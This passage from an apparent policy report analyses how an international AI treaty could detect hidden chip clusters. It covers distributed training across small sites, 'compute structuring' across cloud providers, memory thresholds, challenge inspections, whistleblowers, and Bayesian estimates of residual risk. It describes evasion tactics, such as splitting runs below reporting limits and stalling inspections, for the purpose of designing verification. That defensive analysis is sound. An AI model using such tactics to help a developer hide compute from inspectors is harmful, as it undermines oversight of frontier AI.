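In all these runs, every site must hold a complete copy of the model. Two projects from mid-2026 instead cut the model into slices and gave each participant one slice. Avraham and colleagues trained Pluralis-8B, with 8.6 billion parameters, over 40 days on 330 machines that were mostly consumer graphics cards. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, yet the run achieved 63 per cent of the efficiency of an H100 cluster. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes a model of 100 billion parameters spread over 48 single chips in five American data centres. It trained at about 65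 per cent of the speed of chips in one place. The developers stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, far too few to produce a useful model, so the run tested only the training system.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than the earlier stage of training. Most of the work is generating attempted answers, which separate machines can do with slightly outdated copies of the model. Epoch AI describes a run called INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 machines generated answers to train a 32-billion-parameter model. As developers put more of their computation into reinforcement learning, small sites can do more of a frontier run.

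### How far behind the frontier is it?

Multiplying parameters by tokens by six gives a standard estimate of the computation in a training run. On that basis, even the largest of these runs is far from the frontier:

| Run | Parameters | Spread over | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 48 single chips | 7 × 10^20 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 330 machines, not all at once | 2.6 × 10^22 |
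| Decoupled DiLoCo, 5-billion-parameter test | 5 billion | 8 groups of chips | 3 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20 participants at a time | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Grok 4 (for comparison) | Undisclosed | xAI's own data centre | 5 × 10^26 |

Covenant-72B used about a thousandth as much computation as Grok 4, and about a two-hundredth of the 10^26 FLOP that the middle reference cluster can do in 100 days. Epoch AI found that the largest internet runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had grown fivefold a year. If both rates held, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks training at frontier scale over the internet is technically feasible, but it doubts that internet training will catch up this decade because volunteer networks are unlikely to gather enough chips. Even Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing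 project so far, could have done only about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak.

A government or a large company wouldn't depend on volunteers. Twenty participants with eight B200s each have about 360 H100-equivalents in total, so the middle reference cluster would be about 80 times as large as the one that trained Covenant-72B. The thousandfold gap mostly reflects how few chips these projects had, so it is weak evidence of how large a run the method could support.

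Splitting does waste computation, and the waste grows with the number of sites. From the results of Charles and colleagues, Epoch AI calculates that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computation, so a developer would need 1.5 times as much to get an equally good model. Extending the trend naively to 10,000 sites gives a factor of six. Both figures are close to the fifth root of the number of sites, which gives a rough rule for other cases:

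6 sites: 6^0.2 ≈ 1.4

20 sites: 20^0.2 ≈ 1.8

By this rule, a training run that takes 100 days on the middle reference cluster in one building would take about 140 days if the cluster were split across six. The delay would inconvenience the developer and give inspectors about 40 more days to find the cluster.

The rule may be too pessimistic for frontier models, since Charles and colleagues found that the penalty shrinks as models grow. But nobody has published a test with hundreds of copies of a large model. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) fitted a simulator to experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated to up to 250 times as many copies. In those simulations, drift between copies wasted 10 to 85 per cent of the computation. Rahman, who works at MIRI, nevertheless concludes that a determined developer could exceed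 every existing or proposed limit on training computation using sites too small to need registering, though at much greater cost than in one cluster.

### What splitting does to the search

Scher and Thiergart, who think a state could probably hide 5,000 chips, argue that even modest progress in low-communication training could force inspectors to monitor small sites as well as large ones, and so make verification far more intrusive. For the middle reference size, the evidence changes like this:

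| Evidence | One site with 30,000 H100-equivalents | Six sites with 5,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Probably found if nobody hides it | Each site probably missed |
| Published electricity totals | 40 MW in one country's figures | 40 MW in one country's figures, or 6.5 MW in each of six |
| An honest utility's records | One very large new customer | Six customers that each use as much as a typical feeder carries at its peak |
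| Chip accounts | 30,000 missing | 30,000 missing, or more to make up for lost efficiency |
| Money | About $1 billion for hardware | About the same, plus five more buildings |
| Staff on site | 30 to 50 | 180 to 300 |

Splitting the training over many sites makes it harder to detect by searching for a building, but no harder to detect by tracking chips or money. It also makes the project harder to keep secret, because more people know about it.

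Six sites also give inspectors six chances to find one. If each site has the same chance p of being noticed, and the chances are independent:

chance of finding at least one of n sites = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 10 per cent, the chance of detecting at least one of six sites is about 47 per cent. If p is 2 per cent, it falls to about 11 per cent. But the chances would probably not be independent, because one developer would tend to use the same design and suppliers everywhere. If analysts can't recognise the first hall, they probably won't recognise the other five.

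Finding a single site would also prove less. An undeclared hall with 30,000 linked chips would clearly be a violation, but one with 5,000 might belong to a small cloud company. If the treaty's reporting threshold is above 5,000 chips, the owner would not have had to declare the hall. Inspectors would then have to show that it was being used with others for the same training run.

### When every country passes

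Searching each country more thoroughly doesn't solve the problem of sites spread over several countries. Suppose the six sites are in six countries, and inspectors correctly report that none of the countries contains a cluster of 30,000. Together, the sites still form a cluster of 30,000 that is training a model. If the reporting threshold is 30,000, none of the six governments was required to report its site.

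The undetected amounts add up across countries. If inspectors could rule out anything above 5,000 H100-equivalents in each of 100 low-capability states, up to 500,000 could still go undetected in total, more than the largest reference cluster. If they could rule out only amounts above 30,000 in each, the total could reach 3 million, about as many as now exist outside the United States and China. Only an account of the world's chips can set a tighter upper limit on the total, but estimates of smuggling into China alone differ by more than a million.

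The treaty's wording can fix part of this by counting all linked chips under one user's control as a single cluster, wherever they are, and requiring both the user's home state and each host state to report them. Failing to report them would then be a breach. The inspectorate would also have to pool its findings from different countries, because 5,000 unexplained chips in one country might mean little until the same buyer's name appeared in five more.

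Rented chips need the same treatment. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a run among several cloud companies so that none sees a job large enough to report. The name comes from splitting bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit. Banks look for that pattern, but each cloud company can see only its own part of a training run, so the companies would have to share information about their large customers to detect the splitting.

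### A limit on memory as well as speed

The limit of 16 H100-equivalents in MIRI's draft treaty also applies to linked sites. The treaty treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second or work together on a job. Few buildings other than data centres have connections that fast. But in the example above, DiLoCo needed only 32 megabits per second, almost 800 times less. Such a network would still count as one cluster because its chips work together, but inspectors who found one site would have trouble proving that it was working with others.

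MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore proposes a second limit, on accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. A cluster would have to register if it had more computing power than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, which is the amount 16 H100s have at 80 GB each.

Each DiLoCo site has to hold the whole model, its gradients and the optimiser's records in memory. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could stay under a limit on speed alone and still hold a very large model. Rahman estimates that the new limit would reduce the largest model an unregistered site could train from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion, which works out at 14 bytes of memory per parameter. A developer could then either train a model too small to make good use of the computation, or split a bigger one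 across sites and lose efficiency by passing results between them.

MIRI says the change would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier run and require five times as many sites. Rahman's paper, published a month later, also gives five times as many sites but estimates that a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost roughly 50 per cent more. The change would affect few honest users. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, half the limit, and the computers that film studios use for animation mostly have a different kind of memory. The participants in Covenant-72B would have had to register under either limit, since eight B200s are equivalent to about 18 H100s and have roughly 1,500 GB of memory.

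The memory limit gets weaker as engineers get better at splitting models. Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B ran at 63 and 65 per cent of normal efficiency, which suggests that splitting may reduce efficiency less than it used to, although neither was close to frontier scale. The limit is also useful only in a treaty that restricts very small clusters. A site with 5,000 H100s has 400,000 GB of memory, enough at 14 bytes per parameter for a model of 28 trillion parameters. If a treaty let sites of that size go unreported, a matching memory limit would hardly constrain anyone.

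Rahman also rates other measures, separately for private groups and for states:

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Rewards and protection for staff who report | High | Low |
| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

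A registry works particularly well against split training because splitting is less efficient, so the developer has to buy more chips, and each purchase is another chance to get caught. But the registry still doesn't cover some older chips, and a developer could combine these with newer ones instead of finding 30,000 of the same kind. Google's experiments mixed two generations of its own chips in one run without losing quality.

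Staff are also a risk to the developer, because each site needs people to install and repair the machines, and any of those people might talk. Rahman expects tips from staff to work well against a company. A state can threaten its own citizens and keep foreign investigators away from them, which is why the rating in the right-hand column is low.

### Could anyone keep it secret?

Some writers think training this way is far-fetched. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a defence of Plan A, points out that the largest decentralised run has reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and that even this took AI chips. Phones and home computers would be far worse. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and home computers in the world, and a government could hardly enlist so many unnoticed.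 MIRI is also sceptical about secret networks of AI chips. It expects one to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each, and considers it highly unlikely that the developer could keep all the technicians from talking.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that frontier runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. It also discusses an objection from a critic named Mueller, who argues that AI computing is just distributed computing, so governing it would require control over all distributed computing, which is unrealistic. Mueller's argument seems too strong for now, because every run in the table that came anywhere near a useful size depended on chips that a registry could track or on hundreds of publicly recruited volunteers.

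The argument from secrecy is convincing for phones and fairly convincing for tens of thousands of tiny sites. It is much weaker for six or 20 sites, which would need a few hundred employees, no more than some secret military projects have had. Experiments have already trained that many copies of a model together, though not on that many chips. The developer would still need a billion dollars' worth of chips, so the most likely candidate is a major power with its own stock.

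MIRI expects tens of thousands of sites only because its draft sets such a low limit. If the reporting threshold were set at 30,000 so that inspectors could skip small sites, a developer could put the same chips in half a dozen halls, and far fewer people would have to keep the secret.

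## How is a suspicious site cleared or confirmed?

Inspectors use satellite images, electricity data and chip accounts to list places that could hold a cluster. These sources seldom reveal one outright, and nearly every place on the list will have an innocent explanation. If a software search of a country the size of Paraguay flags about 73 buildings, sharper images might explain all but five. Inspectors can't report that the country has no cluster until they have explained those five, because any of them could hold one.

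In an imaginary case, a disused textile mill has acquired several dozen chillers and a new 40 MW grid connection, but the government has declared no data centre there.

### Asking first

The easiest first step is to ask the government about the site. MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge a question from another member and five days to answer it. They adapted this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Its article on *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* allows ten days for an answer and requires the government to explain how that answer resolves the concern.

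A government's explanation of a suspicious site should include something outsiders can check. Suppose the government says the mill now freezes vegetables. Freezing takes very roughly 100 kWh a tonne, so a plant using 40 MW around the clock would freeze about 9,600 tonnes a day, or 400 lorry loads. If satellite images show only six lorries in the yard, the explanation is false or badly incomplete.

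Inspectors could clear a bitcoin mine faster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that anyone can check the results of mining with near certainty. The owner might pass off another mine's results as its own, so inspectors could ask the owner to switch the mine off at an agreed hour and see whether the output stops. They would also need to check whether the output was enough to account for 40 MW.

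Analysts can check whether the planning file, company register and grid application all describe the same business. Job adverts can also help, because a vegetable-freezing plant, for example, would have little need for engineers who know fibre-optic networks. If doubts remain, the government can invite inspectors in, which would often be the quickest way for an honest government to resolve them.

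### Inside the mill

Scher and colleagues think anyone inside a large data centre would recognise it immediately. An inspector who can open a rack should be able to tell AI servers from ordinary ones within minutes. An H100 server holds eight large processor modules under heavy heat sinks, with bundles of high-speed cable running to neighbouring servers. Four of these servers draw about 40 kW, while a rack of ordinary servers usually draws less than 15 kW. A bitcoin-mining machine has many small chips, hardly any memory and one slow network cable.

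Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors compare the chips' identifiers with the declared inventory. An undeclared hall has no such inventory, but investigators could use the identifiers to trace the chips through sales records to a supplier.

A quick tour could miss a hidden room, so inspectors can check whether the machines they have seen account for the site's electricity use. If 40 MW enters the site and those machines use 10 MW, something else is using the other 30 MW. If inspectors find only empty racks, the utility's meter readings should show whether the building was drawing 40 MW until the previous week, unless someone has altered them.

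### The right to demand a visit

If the government doesn't invite anyone, another country can ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets out the timetable for chemical weapons inspections of this kind. Scher and colleagues modelled their version on these inspections but changed some important rules.

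| | AI treaty draft | Chemical weapons treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Executive Council, by consensus | The visit goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote against it within 12 hours |
| Access to the site | Within 24 hours of the council's call | Within 108 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country, after at least 12 hours' notice |
| Checks on what leaves | Officials may inspect people and vehicles | Inspectors may check vehicles, but not people or their private cars |
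| Inspectors | Both the host and the requesting state approve them | No nationals of either state |
| Yearly limit | 20 per country | None |

The shorter deadline matters because chips are portable. A cluster of 30,000 H100s has 3,750 servers, so a crew emptying the mill in 24 hours would have to remove one every 23 seconds. Under the chemical weapons timetable, the host could have five days between notice and access, or nearly two minutes per server. About a day after the minimum notice, it would have to start recording the vehicles that leave, but people could still walk out with chips in their bags. The AI draft addresses this by letting officials watch the site and search everyone leaving it from the moment the council calls for the visit.

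The consensus rule is a much bigger weakness. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and either could block a visit, even if it had moved some of its own chips into the mill. Under the chemical weapons rules, a visit goes ahead unless three quarters of the council votes to stop it, and the requesting and inspected states don't vote. An AI treaty meant to catch chips moved to a friendly country should probably copy that rule.

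At twenty visits a year, inspectors could easily check five unexplained buildings, but they would need nearly four years to visit all 73 in the Paraguay example. They therefore have to dismiss most false alarms without a visit.

### A power that nobody used

States that have the right to demand an inspection may never use it. In the first 24 years of the chemical weapons treaty, no state requested a challenge inspection, although inspectors had carried out more than 5,500 routine ones by mid-2014. In the treaty's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations but never requested a challenge inspection there. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested one in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites a week after the chemical attack on Douma.

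A request for an inspection is a formal accusation, which may be enough to deter governments from making one. The Chemical Weapons Convention also requires the accuser to supply the information behind its suspicion, which could expose a spy. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed, and if the convention's Executive Council decides the request was an abuse, it can consider making the accuser pay towards the inspection.

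Inspectors also have to be ready to go. In November 2026, the organisation that would carry out a chemical weapons challenge inspection was short a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its share, according to Deutsch (2026) in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*.

Routine visits avoid much of this. Scher and colleagues mention inspecting every aluminium smelter to check that none has become a data centre. A treaty could extend the idea to every site with a grid connection above, say, 5 MW. A low-capability state might have 15 such sites, few enough to visit every year without anyone having to make an accusation. The mill would be on the list because of its new connection. Challenge inspections would then be for places missing from the list, such as a hall with its own gas turbines.

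### Protecting secrets

A government may have honest reasons for keeping inspectors out of part of a building. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this through managed access, in which the host and the inspectors negotiate what the inspectors may see. The host can remove papers, log off computers, cover equipment or have the inspectors pick a random sample of rooms to inspect. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered is unrelated to the suspected violation, perhaps by partly uncovering it.

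An AI treaty would have to change these rules, because they would let the host cover the computers that inspectors need to see. An undeclared cluster is a violation whatever it is computing, so inspectors only need to see the machines themselves, and the host can turn off every screen and keep its data and models private.

Random sampling works well here. Suppose the owner says the mill is an ordinary data centre with 1,000 racks, and 156 of those racks actually hold 5,000 H100s. If inspectors choose 25 racks at random and open them:

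chance of missing every AI rack ≈ (1 − 0.156)^25 ≈ 1.4%

Inspectors would see one fortieth of the racks and have nearly a 99 per cent chance of finding the chips, as long as nobody had influenced which racks they chose.

A locked military room is harder to check. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, proposed that inspectors of weapons such as drones leave secret parts closed but assume they contain AI until the owner shows otherwise. In a building, the power supply limits how much computing hardware a closed room could run. If the cables into the room can carry only 1 MW, and today's chips need at least 1 kW each with cooling, the room can run at most about 1,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors could therefore rule out even the smallest reference cluster without going in, provided they had checked for hidden cables and generators.

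### Who would know?

Somebody first has to suspect the mill, and the initial clue may come from a person. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. Those contributor lists probably leave out most of the people who would know about a hidden building, including construction crews, guards, chip and chiller suppliers, accountants and the officials who approved it.

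The chance that somebody talks depends on how many people know and how likely each of them is to speak. If they decide independently:

| People who know | If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of talking | If each has a 1 in 100 chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 39% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99% |

Nobody knows which column is closer to the truth. People in a secret project also don't decide independently whether to talk. They share loyalties and fears, and the project would have picked them for discretion. AI systems may also take over more of the engineering, which would leave fewer people who could talk.

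Many people who work on a hidden site wouldn't realise they had anything to report. An electrician who wired a mill full of servers wouldn't know whether the government had declared it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests letting employees check their employer's declarations in confidence. For hidden buildings, a public list of declared sites would be simpler, because the electrician could see that the mill wasn't on it.

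Scher and colleagues propose protecting employees, contractors, officials and suppliers who report violations, along with their families. Member states would have to offer them asylum and safe travel, and contracts could not prohibit them from reporting. Their draft doesn't require rewards, since paying people to inform on their own country could be politically awkward. Wasil and colleagues, however, propose payments for verified information. Paying only after independent confirmation would discourage false tips, which would add to the list of buildings to check.

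The best-known precedent for rewarding whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets and pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties their tips lead to. Wasil and colleagues describe a 2016 case in which three people revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion of customers' money a day. The bank settled for $415 million, and the three received $83 million. A comparable reward, 10 per cent of the value of the hardware in a middle-sized cluster, would be about $100 million, although an inspectorate would have to seize and sell the chips to fund it.

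The SEC's record shows that large rewards and legal protection bring in valuable tips, but the share of secrets that come out is unknown because nobody can count the frauds that employees kept quiet about. The SEC's informants also live in a country with independent courts and are usually reporting a company, while someone who reports a secret state project may be committing treason under local law.

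People with no inside knowledge can also help, as neighbours did when they complained about xAI's turbines and about the Iranian bitcoin farm. If the country has a free press, a local reporter who hears that an old mill hums all night could be as useful as a defector.

In a closed state, most of these sources are unavailable. The government can house the staff on site, listen to their calls and threaten their relatives. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes getting around surveillance by having employers regularly send staff to a building the inspectors control, for visits of equal length so that nobody stands out. That could work at a declared AI company, but a government is unlikely to send inspectors the people who work at a cluster it is hiding.

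Hiding a cluster is harder for a low-capability state in one respect, because it would depend on foreign suppliers, engineers and probably chiller technicians, whom it can't easily watch after they go home. A major power could avoid this risk by sending its own vetted staff with its own chips. In that case, rival intelligence agencies would be more likely than whistleblowers to expose the site.

Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as very useful for international checks on clusters of every size from 100,000 H100-equivalents down to 16. They rate satellite images as only somewhat useful for clusters of 1,000 and give them no rating at 100. People can notice chips that a satellite can't, but the whistleblower rating seems too high for the smallest clusters, which two or three people could run.

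### If the host refuses

A small state could refuse to let inspectors into the mill. The usual reply is that refusal is itself evidence, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a treaty could treat it as both a breach of procedure and a sign of a real violation.

Past cases give mixed support for treating obstruction as evidence of a violation. North Korea did have something to hide when it refused a special inspection in 1993. The IAEA had already found signs of undeclared plutonium, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors for much of the 1990s, and the United States and Britain bombed it in 1998, but it had much less to hide than its behaviour suggested. After the 2003 invasion, American-led search teams found none of the stockpiles that many governments had expected.

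How much a refusal reveals depends on how often innocent governments refuse. Suppose other evidence gives the mill a 5 per cent chance of containing a cluster, and a guilty government would refuse 80 per cent of the time. If one innocent government in ten would also refuse, out of national pride or to protect a military secret:

(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%

If only one innocent government in a hundred would refuse, the figure rises to about 81 per cent. Managed access therefore makes refusals more informative, because a government that can shield its secrets from view has fewer innocent reasons to keep inspectors out. Routine visits do the same by making access normal.

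A host could delay an inspection without openly refusing it, by answering every question on the last permitted day and then asking for clarification of the next one. Five days matter little in a 100-day training run, but the draft's article on inspections sets no deadline for the council to decide, and a month of argument would give the project time to finish or move. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests an emergency pause, in which inspectors demand that the suspect computers be off while they investigate. A thermal satellite image could help check that the mill had complied. Inspectors would need strong grounds to demand a pause, because it would be costly for an innocent factory, and an aluminium smelter can't stop for more than a few hours before the metal sets in its pots.

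Evidence of a violation doesn't secure inspectors access to the site either. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the council call for sanctions or require the host to give up AI hardware, and would authorise members to disable a site by force as a last resort. A low-capability state is vulnerable to the milder measures because it imports its chips and spare parts. But a host with a protector on the council might face none of them, since the protector could block sanctions as easily as the visit. Inspectors would then have to list the mill as unresolved and report the maximum size of any cluster there, which for a 40 MW connection is about 40,000 H100-equivalents.

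## How much confidence does a clean record justify?

Suppose inspectors have searched a country and found nothing. They have visited and explained every building that the satellite search flagged, the electricity figures balance, and the chip accounts have no gaps. The country could still be hiding a cluster. The probability that it is depends on how likely a cluster was before the search and how often such a search would miss one.

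### Counting the countries that pass

Bayes' rule combines those two numbers by starting with a probability, called a prior, and revising it in light of new evidence. The rule is easiest to follow by counting.

Imagine 100,000 countries, of which 1 per cent hide a cluster. Inspectors search each country with satellite images, electricity data and chip accounts, which miss a hidden cluster 20, 30 and 20 per cent of the time. (All these inputs are illustrative.) Of the 1,000 countries with a cluster, 200 get past the satellite search. Of those, 60 also get past the electricity check, and 12 get past all three. The other 99,000 countries have nothing to find and pass as well. The share of passing countries that have a cluster is therefore:

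12 ÷ (12 + 99,000) ≈ 0.012%

The general formula, with p for the starting probability and m for the chance that every method misses, is:

remaining probability = (p × m) ÷ (p × m + 1 − p)

In the example, p is 1 per cent and m is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 1.2 per cent. When p is small, the answer is close to p × m, so raising the starting probability to 2 per cent roughly doubles the answer.

Nobody has a good source for the starting probability that a state is hiding a cluster, but nuclear history gives a rough estimate. Roughly 180 states have comprehensive safeguards agreements with the IAEA, and four of them (Iraq, Libya, Syria and North Korea) hid nuclear work from it, or about 2 per cent over half a century. The rate for clusters could be higher, because this count omits states that were never caught and because a cluster is quicker to build than a bomb.

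The starting probability also depends on the search itself, because governments may not cheat if they expect to be caught. Parshall uses a standard result from the theory of inspections, in which a rational cheat goes ahead only if:

chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If a government would gain as much from an undetected cluster as it would lose by being caught, a 50 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it. If it values a frontier model at nine times the penalty, the chance must be 90 per cent. With a better search, therefore, fewer clusters escape detection and fewer governments try to build one. Deterrence depends on how good governments believe the search is, which may differ from how good it actually is.

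### When the methods fail together

Multiplying the three miss rates is correct only if the methods fail for unrelated reasons, and often they won't. A small site is hard to recognise from above and to find in national power figures. A hall dug into a hillside beside a hydroelectric dam would escape both checks. A government that is hiding a cluster can falsify both its utility's records and its customs records. Methods can also depend on the same clues. In 404 Media's report, Epoch AI acknowledges that some data centres will be so obscure that no news story, rumour or database mentions them.

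Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that something of this kind defeats all three methods together, and that they fail independently the rest of the time:

m = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.012 ≈ 11.1%

remaining probability ≈ 0.11%

That is nine times the earlier answer. Adding more methods of the same sort would hardly lower it. If the methods failed independently, a fourth that missed 20 per cent of clusters would cut the figure to a fifth, from 0.012 to 0.0024 per cent. With the shared failure, the figure would fall only from 0.11 to 0.10 per cent.

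Evidence from satellite software suggests that shared failures are common. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (2026) tested software for detecting internal waves, which travel below the sea surface, in radar images. In a test set of roughly 865 confirmed examples, five versions of one model, which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training, all missed the same 106. If their failures had been independent, all five would have missed only about nine of the same examples, even if each version had missed four in ten. Using different model designs and training methods helped, but all the models still missed the same 34 examples. According to the paper, these figures understate the problem because the test set contained only waves that somebody had already found and verified.

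Real inspection methods, such as a satellite search and a customs audit, are less alike than five copies of one program, so they should overlap less, although nobody has measured their overlap.

Random visits avoid much of the problem. If inspectors choose sites at random, their chance of finding a cluster doesn't depend on anyone having noticed a clue, and the miss rate can be calculated instead of judged. Parshall estimates that 235,000 sites in the United States use enough power to conceal 16 AI chips. About 2,650 random visits a year for two years would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing a run of 10^26 FLOP spread over 131 such sites. He assumes that inspectors always find any chips at the sites they visit.

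Random visits are much less effective against a cluster at a single site. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding it, inspectors must visit 95 per cent of the candidate sites. That is hard in the United States, where Parshall counts several hundred sites that could conceal even 2,048 chips, but easy in a country with 15 large grid connections. The visits would still miss a cluster that has its own generators, because it wouldn't be on the list of candidates.

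### A hundred clean countries

A treaty would have to cover many low-capability states. If there are 100 of them, each with a 1 per cent chance of hiding a cluster, then before any search the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. After clean searches everywhere, it is:

Independent misses: 1 − (1 − 0.00012)^100 ≈ 1%

With the shared failure: 1 − (1 − 0.0011)^100 ≈ 11%

A remaining risk that looks negligible for one country is therefore large enough to matter across the whole group. Some people would accept an 11 per cent chance that a treaty has already failed somewhere, but they should do so knowingly.

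The second calculation treats each country's shared failure as a separate piece of bad luck. The failure might instead be the same everywhere, for example because cheats have found a building design that no method can recognise. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that such a design exists and that every cheat uses it. Then 100 clean searches are themselves a bad sign. Inspectors expected about one cluster among the 100 countries. If their methods work, the chance of finding none at all is only 37 per cent, whereas if their methods are blind it is certain. By Bayes' rule, the clean results raise the chance that the methods are blind from 10 to 23 per cent:

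0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.37) ≈ 23%

The chance of at least one hidden cluster is then about 16 per cent. An inspectorate that never finds anything should feel reassured but also begin to doubt its methods, unless it had good reason to expect to find nothing.

### The three reference sizes

The next table repeats the calculation for each reference size, assuming the host is actively hiding the cluster. The miss rates are illustrative and roughly follow the earlier judgements about what each method can detect.

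| | 300,000 H100-equivalents | 30,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by satellite search | 10% | 50% | 95% |
| Missed by electricity data | 20% | 60% | 95% |
| Missed by chip accounts | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| **If the misses are independent** | | | |
| Missed by all three | 0.4% | 15% | 72% |
| Remaining probability, one country | 0.004% | 0.15% | 0.72% |
| At least one cluster in 100 countries | 0.4% | 14% | 52% |
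| **With a 10% shared failure** | | | |
| Missed by all three | 10% | 24% | 75% |
| Remaining probability, one country | 0.10% | 0.24% | 0.75% |
| At least one cluster in 100 countries | 10% | 21% | 53% |

The search lowered the probability of an undeclared 5,000-chip cluster only from 1 per cent to about 0.7 per cent, whether or not the methods fail together.

Shared failure matters most for the largest cluster, because each method is good enough at detecting it that a common blind spot is the main way it could escape notice. A 10 per cent chance of shared failure makes the remaining probability 26 times higher than if the methods failed independently. Ten per cent is probably too pessimistic for a 400 MW campus, which would be hard to hide underground, but even a 2 per cent chance would make the remaining probability six times higher.

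It is also unrealistic to use the same 1 per cent starting probability for all three cluster sizes, because few low-capability states could pay for the largest cluster in secret. The starting probability should fall as cluster size rises, so the gap between the columns should be wider than it is in the table.

### Does another clean year help?

If each year's search is independent of the last, confidence builds quickly. The middle cluster has a 23.5 per cent chance of being missed each year, so the chance of missing it three years in a row would be 0.235^3, or 1.3 per cent. But some causes of failure persist, such as the cluster being under a hill. If the 10 per cent shared failure is permanent, the chance of missing the cluster stays above 10 per cent however many times the search is repeated.

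| Clean years in a row | Remaining probability if each year is a fresh attempt | If the blind spot is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24% | 0.24% |
| 2 | 0.06% | 0.12% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 0.10% |
| 5 | 0.0007% | 0.10% |

In the right-hand column, nearly all the benefit comes by the second year. After that, inspectors would learn more by changing their methods, such as buying thermal images, bringing in analysts who have never seen the country, or visiting randomly chosen sites.

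Both columns assume that no cluster is begun after the start, but a government could begin one later. If half of one per cent of countries did so each year, the remaining probability of a hidden cluster would stop falling at about 0.15 per cent, even with a new search every year, because new clusters would add as much risk as the searches removed. Tracking every new chip would prevent most of this added risk. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if tracking worked, inspectors would need to search for hidden capacity only when the treaty began, since no new chips could reach a hidden site.

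Old searches also lose value as training becomes more efficient. By 2028, about 3,300 chips might do the work of the 30,000 that inspectors ruled out in 2026. A clean search this year can't rule out a project that finished last year and sold its chips.

### Six layers

The most optimistic published view of combined evidence is in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which drew on existing research and 18 interviews with experts. It concludes that states could eventually build six "largely independent" layers of verification, each able to confirm compliance alone if fully developed:

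1. Security features inside AI chips, which could record what the chips do.
2. Devices that intercept data passing between chips.
3. Sensors that measure such things as a data centre's power use.
4. Whistleblower programmes.
5. Interviews with staff.
6. National intelligence agencies.

If each layer missed 30 per cent of violations independently, all six together would miss only 0.07 per cent. That figure is too optimistic for a hidden cluster in a low-capability state. The first three layers work through the chips or equipment attached to them, so they are of little direct use in an undeclared hall unless the chips report their own location. Under the same assumption, the other three layers would together miss 2.7 per cent. Whistleblowing and interviews can fail for the same reason, because staff who are too loyal or frightened to report a cluster will probably lie about it when interviewed.

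*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes the effectiveness of all three personnel layers as unclear and says that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. It lists satellite images only as a supplement, among mechanisms less robust than the six layers. The description of the layers as "largely independent" is therefore a design goal. The layers use different people and equipment, which supports that goal, but no experiment has yet compared their failures.

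Scher and Thiergart are similarly hopeful about human sources. They rate spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as highly feasible and expect such work to take less than a year to set up. But the rating means only that somebody could run the programme, and doesn't measure how many hidden clusters it would miss.

### How much could a major power hide?

The forecasting group AI Futures Project released a scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to control the chip supply, trace existing chips and move them to data centres that each side can audit. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, reports the group's estimate that the two countries could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, mostly from suppliers' customer records and the size of big data centres.

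A supplement on covert projects estimates how much of the world's AI computing power China could acquire without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States enforces the deal competently. The median estimate is about 0.5 per cent, with an 80 per cent interval of 0.1 to 1.4 per cent. Even without unambiguous evidence, American analysts might be very suspicious.

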